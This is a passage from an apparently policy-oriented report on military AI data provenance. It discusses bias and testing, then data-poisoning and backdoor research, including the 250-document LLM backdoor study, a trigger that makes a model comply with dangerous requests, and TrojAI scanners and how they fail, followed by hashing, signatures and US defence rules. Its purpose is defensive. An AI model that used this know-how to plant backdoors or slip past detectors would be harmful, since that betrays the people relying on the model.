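SIPRI followed this with *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law*, which draws on a workshop of 15 experts in February 2025. It describes two ways bias can harm civilians and lead an attacker to break international humanitarian law. A system may misidentify civilians, for example by classifying men who are hunting or firing guns at a celebration as fighters. Or it may fail to detect them, perhaps because its training data contained no one in a wheelchair, or because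 it estimates the number of civilians from phone activity in an area where few people have phones.

Testers can find misidentified people by reviewing a system's alarms. Undetected people trigger no alarm, so to find them someone has to search the original pictures or know from another source who was there.

SIPRI also warns that the fit between data and place can worsen during a war. For instance, people flee along new routes, and more people have disabilities. A classifier that passed a local test in March may need another in September. SIPRI concludes that nobody can remove bias entirely, and recommends representative datasets, tests for bias, and limits on how forces use the systems. These recommendations are sensible, but SIPRI's workshop discussed hypothetical cases, so it provided no estimate of how often such errors occur. A dataset can also only be representative of a particular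 population, so a force that doesn't know where it will fight doesn't yet know which population its data should represent.

### Testing the system instead of the data

An engineer could object that testers found all of these faults without tracing the training data. Perhaps the force should ignore the data's origin and use its own photographs from the area of operations to test the finished system. The force could choose the photographs at random, label them by its own rule and keep them secret from the seller.

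In the example with armed trucks, 400 random local photographs would be plenty to expose the shortcut. The model would raise an alarm on about 122 of them, and only about four of those alarms would be correct. The force could reject the model without learning about the news coverage and the sales advertisements. It could do the same with a foundation model whose developer disclosed nothing. Even with good records, the test would still have been necessary. Liu and colleagues carefully documented how they made ATRNet-STAR and suspected that backgrounds were causing errors in new scenes, but Shaya's masking experiments were needed to measure the shortcut.

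The objection is largely right about common cases in a place the force can already photograph, where a good local test is better evidence than any account of where the training data came from. A verifier can also hide or replace the background in the test pictures, as Belloni and colleagues did. This test needs only a finished model. Shaya's version requires training new networks, so it suits a purchased dataset but not a model the buyer cannot retrain.

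The local test set also needs its own provenance record. If drone crews fly only in clear weather along roads where they expect the enemy, their photographs have a selection bias too. The force can avoid this by choosing flight times and map squares at random and recording what it left out. This is much easier than reconstructing a broker's sources, because the force controls the collection.

The number of photographs can also overstate how much evidence they provide. Suppose the 400 consist of 20 pictures from each of 20 flights. Pictures from one flight share the same light, landscape and often the same vehicles, so the model tends to get them right or wrong together. If n photographs come in groups of m and the correlation between errors within a group is r, they provide about as much evidence as n/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 400 photographs are equivalent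 to only about 38. Making more flights and using fewer pictures from each would be better.

### Whether the test pictures were already in the training data

A common reply to the objection is that nobody can trust a test without knowing that the test pictures were absent from the training data. This matters little if the army takes new photographs after the developer has finished training, since they cannot have been in the training data. It matters more for archive pictures and commercial satellite images, because whoever sold them to the army may also have supplied them to the developer.

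Including training pictures in a test can raise a model's score considerably. If a model is right on 99 percent of the pictures it was trained on and 70 percent of new ones, it will score about 79 percent on a test in which 30 percent of the pictures are from the training data (0.3 × 99 + 0.7 × 70 = 78.7). Near-copies can have a similar effect. For example, a new photograph of an army depot may show the same lorries in the same bays as an older picture in the training data.

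When the developer will not disclose its data, the force can compare the model's scores on pictures taken before training ended with its scores on pictures taken afterwards. A much higher score on the older pictures suggests that the model has memorised some of them, although changes in the place could also explain the difference. If the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer could use the test pictures to train the next version, so the force should get a promise that it won't, or take new pictures for every test.

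### Places that the force has not photographed

A force buying a classifier today may not know where it will fight in five years. Shaya's results suggest that, at least for radar, a good score in one kind of landscape is a poor predictor of performance in another. Testing across five regions, four seasons, three kinds of light, four viewing angles and two sensors would mean covering 480 combinations, or 48,000 photographs at 100 per combination. The force's aircraft may also be barred from many of the places until a war begins.

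Records of origin cannot replace these tests, but they help a tester decide which to do first. If the records show that all the training pictures come from deserts in summer, the tester should start with snow and forest. Without such records, the tester has to spread a limited number of test pictures over all the conditions, or guess which conditions are most likely to cause trouble.

After deployment, software can help detect that conditions have changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) compares several such tools. Those that examined images in batches generally detected changes better than those that judged single images, but took longer. A detector needs a sample of normal images for comparison. A force without access to the training data can use the images from its own local test, so that an alert means operating conditions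 have moved away from those it tested. The alert does not show whether the classifier still works in the new conditions, so someone still has to label some of the new images and check.

### Rare cases

Rare cases are the hardest to test. The 400 local photographs that exposed the false alarms would contain only about eight armed trucks. If the model found four of them, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 16 to 84 percent. Estimating the rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 armed trucks. Because only 2 percent of trucks are armed, the force would need about 4,800 random photographs to find that many. For a vehicle that makes up 0.2 percent, it would need about 48,000.

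Testers can save work by looking for armed trucks on purpose and measuring the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately. The share of correct alarms is then

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of trucks that are armed, d is the detection rate and f is the share of unarmed trucks that set off an alarm. With π at 2 percent, d at 50 percent and f at 30 percent, this gives 3.3 percent again. If fighting raised π to 10 percent, about 16 percent of alarms would be correct, even though the model had not changed. But armed trucks that analysts can find on purpose are probably the easier ones to see, so a detection rate measured on them may be too high.

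Some objects have too few examples for a precise test. If a force can photograph only 20 ambulances of a local type and the model mistakes none of them for a military vehicle, the true error rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). Taking hundreds more pictures of the same 20 ambulances would teach the force little about others with different markings.

Shaya also tested what happens when training data cover most vehicles well but leave gaps for a few. All 40 vehicle types had training images at 15 degrees, and 30 of them also had images at 60 degrees. In tests at 60 degrees, the networks recognised only 9 percent of the images of the other ten types and mislabelled about 90 percent of them as one of the 30 types. Accuracy had been 22 percent when none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, so adding images of some vehicles had made the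 networks worse at recognising the rest.

The networks still identified about 69 percent of the 30 well-covered types, so a test that used mostly those types would have looked fairly reassuring. As a simple precaution, Shaya suggests passing an image to a human analyst whenever its viewing angle is far from that of the nearest training image of any vehicle it might show. The radar operator always knows the angle of the new image, but the force also needs to know the angles of the training images for each vehicle. It cannot apply the rule if the seller has lost those records or refuses to share them.

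## Looking for deliberate tampering

A force can expose a shortcut with a few hundred local photographs, because the shortcut causes errors on ordinary pictures. Data poisoning, the deliberate alteration of training data, can give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The poisoning may therefore cause no errors on ordinary pictures.

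### Why accuracy tests miss backdoors

Suppose a saboteur has altered the army's winter photographs so that the classifier labels any tank with a certain painted mark as a lorry. Hardly any of the held-out photographs show the mark, so the classifier scores 95 percent, as it would have without the tampering. If a few altered photographs end up in the held-out set, their labels are also false, so the classifier's wrong answers count as correct. New photographs taken where the classifier will be used will not expose the backdoor unless one shows a marked tank, and the testers do not know which mark to look for.

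Cruder poisoning is easier to catch. *AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO of attacks on software that detects military vehicles, points out that an ordinary test would show if the model failed on every tank. It also distinguishes attacks that change both pictures and labels from "clean-label" attacks, which change the pictures subtly and leave the labels correct. Analysts who relabel a sample might notice the first kind, but would mark every label in the second kind as right.

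Software that finds objects in a picture can fail in more ways than software that only names them. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) describes attacks that make a detector mislabel objects, miss them or report objects that are not there.

Experiments confirm that backdoors can leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes tests on software that checks whether a face shown to a camera is live or a fake, such as a photograph. The researchers poisoned part of the training data so that fakes with the trigger passed as live. Overall accuracy did not fall significantly, so an administrator monitoring it would have had little reason to suspect tampering. The attack worked better on some detection methods than on others.

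### Whether outsiders can alter web datasets

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the dataset. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined whether an outsider could do so. Makers of large image collections often publish only web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately, so a picture can change after the makers have looked at it. Some addresses were on domains whose registration had lapsed, which anyone could buy. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two popular datasets.

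They bought a few such addresses for each of ten datasets, served no pictures from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. On their own computers, they then simulated an attack with 1,000 altered images, or 0.00025 percent of LAION-400M. The trained model misclassified the chosen picture 60 percent of the time.

Text collections had a similar weakness. Wikipedia publishes copies of itself on a regular schedule, and Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edits that an attacker could have made false changes to 6.5 percent of English articles just before they were copied. They did not account for obstacles such as limits on how fast one person can edit.

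They also looked for signs that somebody had already used the first method. In two datasets, they searched for websites that had changed hands and now served different images. They found one, whose new owner was showing advertisements, and saw nothing malicious.

Six of the datasets now come with digital fingerprints of their images, and the most popular download tool now has an option to check them. But three large datasets released after the research first appeared had none. The check also rejects many harmless images. Of the 3.3 million images in one 2018 collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original fingerprints. A force that insisted on a match would discard the other 1.8 million, although many had probably just been resized or saved in another format.

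### The study with 250 documents

Even 0.01 percent of a huge dataset is a lot of material for an attacker to control, and researchers used to assume that poisoning a larger model took proportionally more poisoned data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team came from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

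The researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or part of one), though some of the smaller models got half or double that amount. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data and repeated each combination three times, which made 72 models. Each poisoned document contained a normal passage, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. Anthropic explains that the team chose gibberish partly because they could measure it without further training.

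The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. Text was already visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training, whereas 100 documents were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. That was 0.0035 percent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 percent for the largest, yet the attack worked about equally well on both.

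Smaller experiments gave similar results for other behaviours. One backdoor made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model to comply with dangerous requests only when they came with a trigger. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the amount of clean data rose from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Diluting a suspect fine-tuning dataset with good data may therefore give a contractor very little protection.

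The figure of 250 documents comes from tests of one simple behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. The study does not establish whether it holds for much larger models or for complicated behaviours, such as writing subtly faulty code. The researchers also did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the later stages that turn a model into a usable assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. They placed nothing on the public web, so they did not show that an outsider could get 250 documents into a real developer's training data. Anthropic argues that the difficulty of getting documents into that data limits attackers more than the number of documents they need.

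### Attacks on detectors of military vehicles

Results for military images are much less alarming. Liezenga and colleagues collected 1,456 public photographs of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They poisoned part of the training set by adding a small coloured square to pictures and changing the labels to "military truck", then fine-tuned two common detectors on the set. They counted the attack as successful if a detector classified something else as a military truck when the square was present.

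| Share of training images poisoned | Highest success rate | What happened to ordinary performance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | Small fall |
| 30% | 39% | Clear fall |
| 40% | 52% | Large fall |

In the most successful run, the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, fell from 94.2 to 71.5 on clean pictures, so an ordinary test would have caught the problem. The detector often mislabelled as many pictures without the square as pictures with it. Part of the measured success therefore came from training on wrong labels.

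This was one attack on a small dataset of fairly large, easy objects, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer pictures. But *BadDet+* (2026) also reports that earlier attacks on object detectors have limited practical effect, and that they still fail in some cases even when much more of the data is poisoned. An adversary who can alter only the data seems to have a harder time attacking detectors than one who also controls the training.

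Liezenga and colleagues describe research on poisoning object detectors as limited, and there is even less evidence for satellite and radar images. Some work that sounds relevant, such as *SRAW-Attack* (2026), covers a different kind of attack. That paper presents a way to deceive radar target recognition by distorting the images given to a finished model, without altering its training data. The attack exploits radar models' reliance on the background, and puts more of the distortion there because people are less likely to notice it.

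### How much inspection it takes

Whether analysts can find poisoned items by looking depends mostly on how many there are. If a share p of the items is poisoned and an inspector recognises a poisoned item with probability q, the chance of finding at least one among n random items is

1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ

If 0.01 percent of a dataset is poisoned, an inspector who recognizes every poisoned item has about a 9.5 percent chance of finding at least one in a random sample of 1,000 items. When the poisoned share p is small, a 95 percent chance requires a sample of about 3/(pq) items, where q is the probability that the inspector recognizes a poisoned item.

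| Poisoned items | Inspections for a 95% chance, perfect inspector | Inspector who recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of a dataset | 9 | 19 |
| 0.01% of a dataset | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| 250 documents in 10 million | 120,000 | 240,000 |
| 250 documents in 260 million | 3.1 million | 6.2 million |

The last row roughly matches the 13-billion-parameter model, if its training documents averaged 1,000 tokens. Checking even 120,000 documents at one a minute would take a person about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. By contrast, analysts who relabelled 400 photographs would almost certainly notice an attack like the one at TNO.

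Recognising a poisoned item may be the harder part. In the army's 200,000 photographs, 0.01 percent is 20 pictures. If 6 percent of the labels are wrong anyway, a marked tank labelled "lorry" is one of about 12,000 errors, and the analyst who finds it has no particular reason to suspect sabotage. Correcting ordinary label errors therefore also improves security, because deliberate errors are easier to spot when there are fewer accidental ones.

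If an inspector does recognise one poisoned picture, the force knows that somebody has tampered with the dataset, and software can search all of it for the same mark. But finding no poisoned pictures in a sample of 1,000 is very weak evidence that nobody has tampered with it.

### Filtering the data

Software can check every item, which people cannot. Liezenga and colleagues built a filter from an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then tries to rebuild it. They trained it on ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes fairly well and the coloured squares badly. The filter divides each picture into small areas and flags the picture if the error in the worst-rebuilt area is unusually large.

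The filter's score is the probability that it rates a random poisoned picture as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would score 0.5. The filter scored 0.94 on the military vehicles and 0.97 on two civilian datasets. Another method scored 0.90 on the military vehicles but only 0.63 on one of the civilian datasets, so a filter that works on one dataset may fail on another.

These scores come from a test in which half the pictures were poisoned. Suppose a filter catches 90 percent of poisoned pictures and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. Among the army's 200,000 photographs, it would flag 18 of the 20 poisoned ones along with about 20,000 clean ones. Analysts would still have only about a tenth as many pictures to check.

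The filter's main weakness is that it looks for visible squares, so it might miss a clean-label attack that makes faint changes across the whole picture. Filtering can fail more completely with text. Souly and colleagues cite research in which a model learned a planted response that never appeared in its training data.

Filters also need some data known to be clean. The TNO filter uses clean pictures to decide how much rebuilding error is normal, and *SAGE* (2026) proposes cleaning a poisoned dataset by comparing it with verified examples. A force with no dataset of known origin would have to make one first, but a small one might be enough.

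### Scanning a trained model

A force that buys a finished model usually has no training data to filter. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran the TrojAI programme to address this situation. Its teams received trained models without the training data and had to identify which ones had backdoors, or "Trojans". *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, and kept the test models hidden from the teams.

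The teams settled on two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters. It is fast, but it needs similar models for comparison and works less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to search for a small change to the input that reliably produces one particular wrong answer. If adding a tiny pattern makes the model label almost every picture a "lorry", the model probably has a backdoor.

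The table gives the best trigger-inversion score in each round of tests. As with the TNO filter, 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Kind of model | Rounds | Best score in each round | Models in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86–0.93 | 100–288 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.93–0.96 | 144–185 |
| Smaller language models | 5 | 0.92–0.95 | 360–504 |
| Reinforcement learning (trained by trial and error) | 2 | 1.00 | 238–296 |
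| Cyber security | 2 | 0.71–0.99 | 48–120 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |

The perfect score for large language models is less impressive than it looks because it rests on 12 test models whose backdoors used fixed phrases as both triggers and responses. One of the winning methods relies on the fixed responses. Once the first word of a planted response appears, a backdoored model tends to produce the rest with high probability, so the method tries each possible first word and checks whether a sentence with suspiciously high probability follows. A backdoor that made a model give slightly worse advice about one country would probably not produce such a sentence.

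The testers also tried the detectors on models with less reliable backdoors. On large language models, the four detectors with perfect scores did worse, and the worst result was about as good as guessing. In an earlier round on question answering, scores had typically dropped by less than 0.05, so unreliable backdoors are not always much harder to find. An unreliable backdoor can still be useful to an enemy. If a mark hides a tank only 20 percent of the time, there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten marked tanks will go unnoticed (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

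Reese and colleagues report that detectors often overfitted to the models in one round, and that changes in how a model had been trained could disrupt them. The largest models in the programme had 9 billion parameters, and the report calls current large language models an unsolved security problem. For object detectors, *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* notes that one existing scanner fails when an attack has no specific pair of true and false classes, and that another works only on certain object detector designs.

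The scanners also raised false alarms on clean models, some of which had learned shortcuts that resembled backdoors, such as associating cows with grass. These alarms can still be useful to a military force, because an enemy could exploit an accidental weakness as well as a planted one, but a positive scan is poor evidence of sabotage.

Suppose a scanner catches 85 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 15 percent of clean ones, and that 1 percent of the models on offer have backdoors. Only about 5 percent of the flagged models would have one. Among the models that passed, the share with backdoors would fall from 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. A scan is therefore worth doing on any model whose parameters the force can obtain. Passing it lowers the risk of a backdoor, but nobody can measure what that risk was before the scan.

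### Removing a backdoor

Deleting files does not change a purchased foundation model, so a force can only try to repair it, usually by training it further on clean data. Souly and colleagues did this with the model that switched to German. Every version of the backdoor had worked almost perfectly before the further training. It then weakened slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data.

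The TrojAI teams tried to counter backdoors by training the model further, removing parts of the network, training a new model to imitate the old one, and blocking suspicious inputs. Some of these methods made the backdoor less effective while keeping most of the model's accuracy, but none could guarantee that it was gone. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot measure whether the repair worked. Fine-tuning on more data from the same broker might also restore the backdoor.

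### What records of origin add

None of these methods requires records of where the data came from, but such records can make the search far smaller. Suppose the army's records show that 192,000 of its 200,000 photographs came from sources an enemy could hardly have reached, and the other 8,000 came from a broker who bought them from strangers. If the 20 poisoned pictures are all among those 8,000, a random sample of about 1,100 of them has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. Without the records, the sample would need about 28,000 photographs. The analysts could also inspect all 8,000.

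Dates can also narrow the search. An attack through lapsed websites affects only people who download the pictures after the website changes hands, so a dated record could rule out this attack for an early copy of a dataset but not for a later one. Narrowing the search works only if the records are right about who had access to which data. If the enemy had bribed a labeller who worked on the 192,000, the army would have searched the wrong data and missed the tampering.

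An obvious way to tamper with a trusted source is through people who have legitimate access to it. Reese and colleagues cite a press report that an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance sabotaged a model's training by altering code. Few details are public, but the report suggests that even a junior employee can do damage.

An enemy may be able to tamper with training data without access to any computers. Liezenga and colleagues suggest that an adversary could attach patterns to vehicles or buildings that it expects the other side to photograph. The other side's own drone crews would then collect pictures containing the patterns, and the provenance record would be accurate about the crew, the camera and the date. Even correct labels would not fully prevent harm, since a model might learn to associate a pattern with lorries if it had appeared only on lorries.

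A force should probably focus most of its inspection on the data sources an enemy could most easily reach, but also check some of the trusted ones at random. If it never checked the trusted sources, a well-informed saboteur would choose one of them.

### Evidence of real attacks

Almost all of the evidence on poisoning comes from researchers who attacked models they had trained or fine-tuned themselves. It shows what an adversary could do under certain conditions, but includes no case of an enemy poisoning the training data of a military system in service. Carlini and colleagues found no real attack, but their search covered only one method, two civilian web datasets and the period up to 2023. The ByteDance case is closer to real sabotage, though it involved a commercial model and the tampering was reportedly with code rather than data.

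This is weak evidence about whether such attacks are rare or common. A force that discovered one would have good reasons to keep it secret, and a system with a backdoor appears to work normally until the trigger appears. But an enemy would have to guess which data a force will use, plant the poison perhaps years ahead, and hope that it survives filtering and further training. Feeding the system false information while it is in use is often simpler.

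Bresnick and Probasco (2026) argue in *The Data Is the Target* that growing reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible military strategy. They point to systems such as the Maven Smart System, which US forces use for tasks including targeting decisions. An enemy could deceive such a system with decoy vehicles or false reports even if its training data and model were sound. A complete history of the training data would not help against this. The force would need to know where incoming images and reports came from and compare them with data from other sensors.

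The two dangers also call for different repairs. Once analysts identify a decoy, they can discard the false report and keep using the model, whereas a poisoned model keeps its backdoor until someone repairs or replaces it. But a decoy can also corrupt the next version of the model if a force trains that version on saved operational data, because a decoy that fooled the analysts may be labelled as a tank in the training set.

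## Keeping a record of origin that others can check

Reliable records could cut the army's search for poisoned pictures from 200,000 photographs to 8,000. But the analysts who rely on such records usually did not write them, and may be working years later, after the supplier has gone out of business. They need a way to check that nobody has altered the records and that the records match their files.

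### What the record contains and when to write each entry

Suppose the army gives each supplier of photographs a number, and source 17 is an insurer's dashboard cameras. Its record could look like this:

| Entry | When someone writes it | Example for source 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Before the first file arrives | Dashboard cameras in insured lorries |
| Collector | At collection | The insurer's claims department |
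| Purpose | Before collection | To settle disputes about accidents |
| Method | At collection | Camera model, dates, roads, and what makes a camera save a picture |
| Processing | After each change | Number plates blurred, with the name and version of the program |
| Labelling | When each batch is finished | Labelling firm, worker's number, and the instructions in use |
| Storage | On arrival and after each move | Which server, and who can change files on it |
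| Transfers | On the day | From whom, to whom, and on what conditions |
| Versions | Whenever anyone adds, removes or alters files | Version 2 adds sources 17 to 31 |
| Models | At the start of each training run | Model B, trained on version 2 |

The entry on method can matter a great deal. If the cameras save a picture only when the driver brakes hard, the collection will contain many vehicles that got in the way and few parked ones. The insurer's engineers know this today, but perhaps nobody at the firm will in three years. Anyone who later fills a gap in the record should give the dates of both the event and the entry, so that readers can tell the entry was reconstructed afterwards.

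*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the software company Red Hat, would add technical context to the record, such as the sensor's calibration and the cleaning scripts. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) is mostly about personal data, but its advice on transfers applies here too. Both organisations in a transfer should record when they shared the data, with whom, on what basis and under what conditions. The paper observes that people usually lose sight of data once it passes from one organisation or piece of software to another.

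Each photograph needs its own number and its source's number, and both must be kept whenever datasets are merged. At 500 bytes per photograph, the list for all 200,000 takes up only 100 megabytes. Removing duplicates can easily make the list incomplete. If sources 9 and 17 both supplied a photograph and software deletes one copy, the row for the remaining copy should name both sources. Otherwise, someone who later removes everything from source 17 may leave that photograph in.

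### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

Some dataset makers publish digital fingerprints called cryptographic hashes. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same string. The army can hash every photograph and then hash the list of hashes, so that one string identifies a whole version of the dataset.

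A matching hash shows that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier, but that earlier file may have been bad. The army also has to store the reference hashes separately from the files, because a saboteur who can replace both a picture and its hash will leave no mismatch.

A digital signature connects a statement to whoever made it. The signer has a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. Software computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the statement, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the statement. If a broker signs the statement "Source 17 took these pictures in January 2024", the army can establish that someone with the broker's key signed it and that nobody has altered it since. The broker may still be lying or mistaken, or a thief may have used the key. Even if the statement is false, the signed copy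 is useful evidence in a contract dispute.

The most detailed official advice on using these tools is *AI Data Security* (2025), by America's National Security Agency and partner agencies. It recommends signing the original data and having anyone who later changes it sign the new version. A lasting change to a file, such as cropping, should create a new entry so that the old file remains available. The paper also recommends a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not remove them. In one common design, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks every later link. A broker who controls the whole ledger could still rewrite all of it unless the army keeps its own copy of the latest hash. The army also cannot use the ledger to detect a transfer that nobody recorded.

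A bill of materials lists a product's components. Software companies use machine-readable ones to find every product that contains a faulty component. *Data Provenance*, a short guide from the American research organisation RAND, recommends a version for machine learning called CycloneDX. If each contractor listed its datasets, versions, suppliers and hashes in such a format, a force could search hundreds of systems for one supplier in minutes. Missing or wrong entries would make the search less reliable. Sidhpurwala and colleagues concede that the standards for recording provenance are unfinished, so two contractors' lists may not be compatible.

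### A recall when one of 40 sources is faulty

In a hypothetical case, the army has trained five classifiers on successive versions of its collection, which grew to 40 sources. A patrol drone then reports a tank at a ski resort. Analysts find that the labellers for source 17, which supplied 6,000 photographs, had marked snow groomers, the tracked machines that prepare ski runs, as tanks.

The army's record gives the contents of each version:

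- Version 1 has sources 1 to 16.
- Version 2 has sources 1 to 31.
- Version 3 has all 40 sources.
- Version 4 has every source except 17, which the army had dropped because a licence expired.

| Model | How the army trained it | Where it is in use | What the army does |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | From scratch on version 1 | Depot gates | Keeps it in service |
| B | From scratch on version 2 | Patrol drones | Withdraws it and retrains without source 17 |
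| C | From scratch on version 3 | Convoy cameras | Withdraws it and retrains without source 17 |
| D | Fine-tuned from model B on version 4 | Watchtowers | Withdraws it and rebuilds it from the new model B |
| E | From scratch on version 4 | Supply drones | Keeps it in service |

Model D is easy to miss because its own fine-tuning data contain nothing from source 17. It started from model B, which had already learned the mistake. The army therefore has to record each new model's starting model as well as its training data. It should also check whether model B suggested labels for any later photographs, since that would carry the mistake into versions that never contained source 17.

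The test scores need correcting too. If the army drew its held-out photographs at random from versions 2 and 3, some came from source 17, and the test counted models B and C as correct when they classified snow groomers as tanks.

Without lineage, the army would know only that some of its photographs came from source 17, so all five models would be suspect. It could still photograph some snow groomers and test which models classify them as tanks. To retrain, it would have to find the bad photographs. Checking all 200,000 at one a minute would take about 3,300 hours. But this fault affects only pictures labelled "tank", and if there are 12,000 of those, checking them would take 200 hours.

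The army can manage without lineage here because it knows what the mistake looks like. If it instead learned that a saboteur had worked at source 17, nobody would know what to photograph or which labels to check. The army could ask source 17 for its original files and search for matches, though exact hashes would miss resized copies. If that failed, it would have to discard the whole collection and all five models, or accept the risk.

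A purchased foundation model is harder to deal with, because only its developer can tell whether source 17 went into it. The NSA advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a model is free from known compromised data. A certificate signed in March does not cover a fault discovered in June, so the buyer also needs the developer's promise to report any source that later turns out to be bad.

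Other forces may have bought the same photographs. MeriTalk's *House Unveils $1.15 Trillion Defense Bill for Fiscal 2027* reports that a defence bill in the US House of Representatives would create a programme to report, track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The programme could spread the warning about source 17, but each office would still need lineage records to know whether the warning applied to its models.

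### Official guidance and what is binding

The NSA wrote its advice with agencies including the FBI, the American cyber security agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice goes further than most of what armed forces currently ask of suppliers. The agencies recommend that an organisation verify its dataset certificate before each training run and stop the run if the check fails. They also recommend that organisations without the resources to check web-crawled data properly avoid using it until there are better ways to establish trust. The advice is not compulsory, and CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) says only that defence contractors and owners of national security systems are "encouraged" to review it.

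Some of the advice is also out of date. The agencies suggest adding clean data to outnumber poisoned examples when there are few of them, but this did little against the backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested later in 2025. They are more candid about filtering training data for foundation models, which they call a best-effort endeavour for which nobody can yet prescribe precise methods.

American law has since moved closer to a requirement. The annual defence act of December 2025 orders the Pentagon to adopt an AI security policy within 180 days, including standards for auditing systems and protecting them from manipulation (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, 2025). The next section orders a security framework that covers data poisoning and the data used to develop a system (AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513*, 2025). That section already binds the Pentagon, but it won't bind contractors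 until the Pentagon changes its procurement rules. According to Mondaq's *CMMC for AI*, the framework should also become part of the cyber security certification that defence contractors need. The Pentagon has to take slower development into account when it writes the rules, so it is far from certain that they will require detailed data records.

In June 2026, Representative Bynum's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed barring the Pentagon from signing, renewing or extending a contract for anything that uses AI unless the contractor first supplied a machine-readable bill of materials. The contractor would also have to deliver an updated version within 48 hours of a request. Each dataset would need 12 entries, including its creator, supplier, country of origin, lineage, processing history and a reference for checking its integrity.

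That would be enough to carry out the recall of source 17. It might not show why the labels were wrong, because the list does not include the purpose of collection or the labelling instructions. A contractor could, however, choose to include the instructions under processing history. The amendment would also apply to the data behind foundation models. A contractor using a model from a secretive developer could not complete the form, and unlike the origin statement in a negotiated contract, the amendment does not explicitly allow "unknown" as an answer.

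The proposal is not law. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate bills in July and listed no AI bill of materials in either, although the comparison was selective. The House passed its version that month (Breaking Defense, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*, 2026). On 6 October the two chambers were still reconciling their bills, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

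Two binding measures from the autumn of 2026 deal mainly with problems other than recording the origin of training data. Pentagon guidance issued in October sets out how officials should buy "unbiased" language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that officials may ask how a developer trained its model, depending on the use and the risk. But the White House memorandum behind the guidance does not apply to national security systems, as The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* points out. The other measure is a contract clause from the General Services Administration, which buys for the American government. The Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that the clause protects government data that users put into language models and requires notice of changes to the model.

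| Measure | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security*, May 2025 | Nobody | Tracking origin, hashes, signatures, suppliers' certificates |
| Section 1512, December 2025 | The Pentagon | Security policy, auditing, integrity |
| Section 1513, December 2025 | The Pentagon, and contractors after a change in procurement rules | Poisoning, tampering, security of development data |
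| Bynum's amendment, June 2026 | Nobody unless Congress adopts it | Twelve entries for each dataset |
| Pentagon guidance, October 2026 | Officials buying language models, and sellers through their contracts | Neutrality and accuracy, with optional questions on training |
| General Services Administration clause, October 2026 | Sellers of certain language models to that agency | Government data and notice of changes |

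None of the binding measures clearly requires a contractor to state where its training data came from, so a project office that wants this information still has to require it in its own contract.

### Recovering origin afterwards

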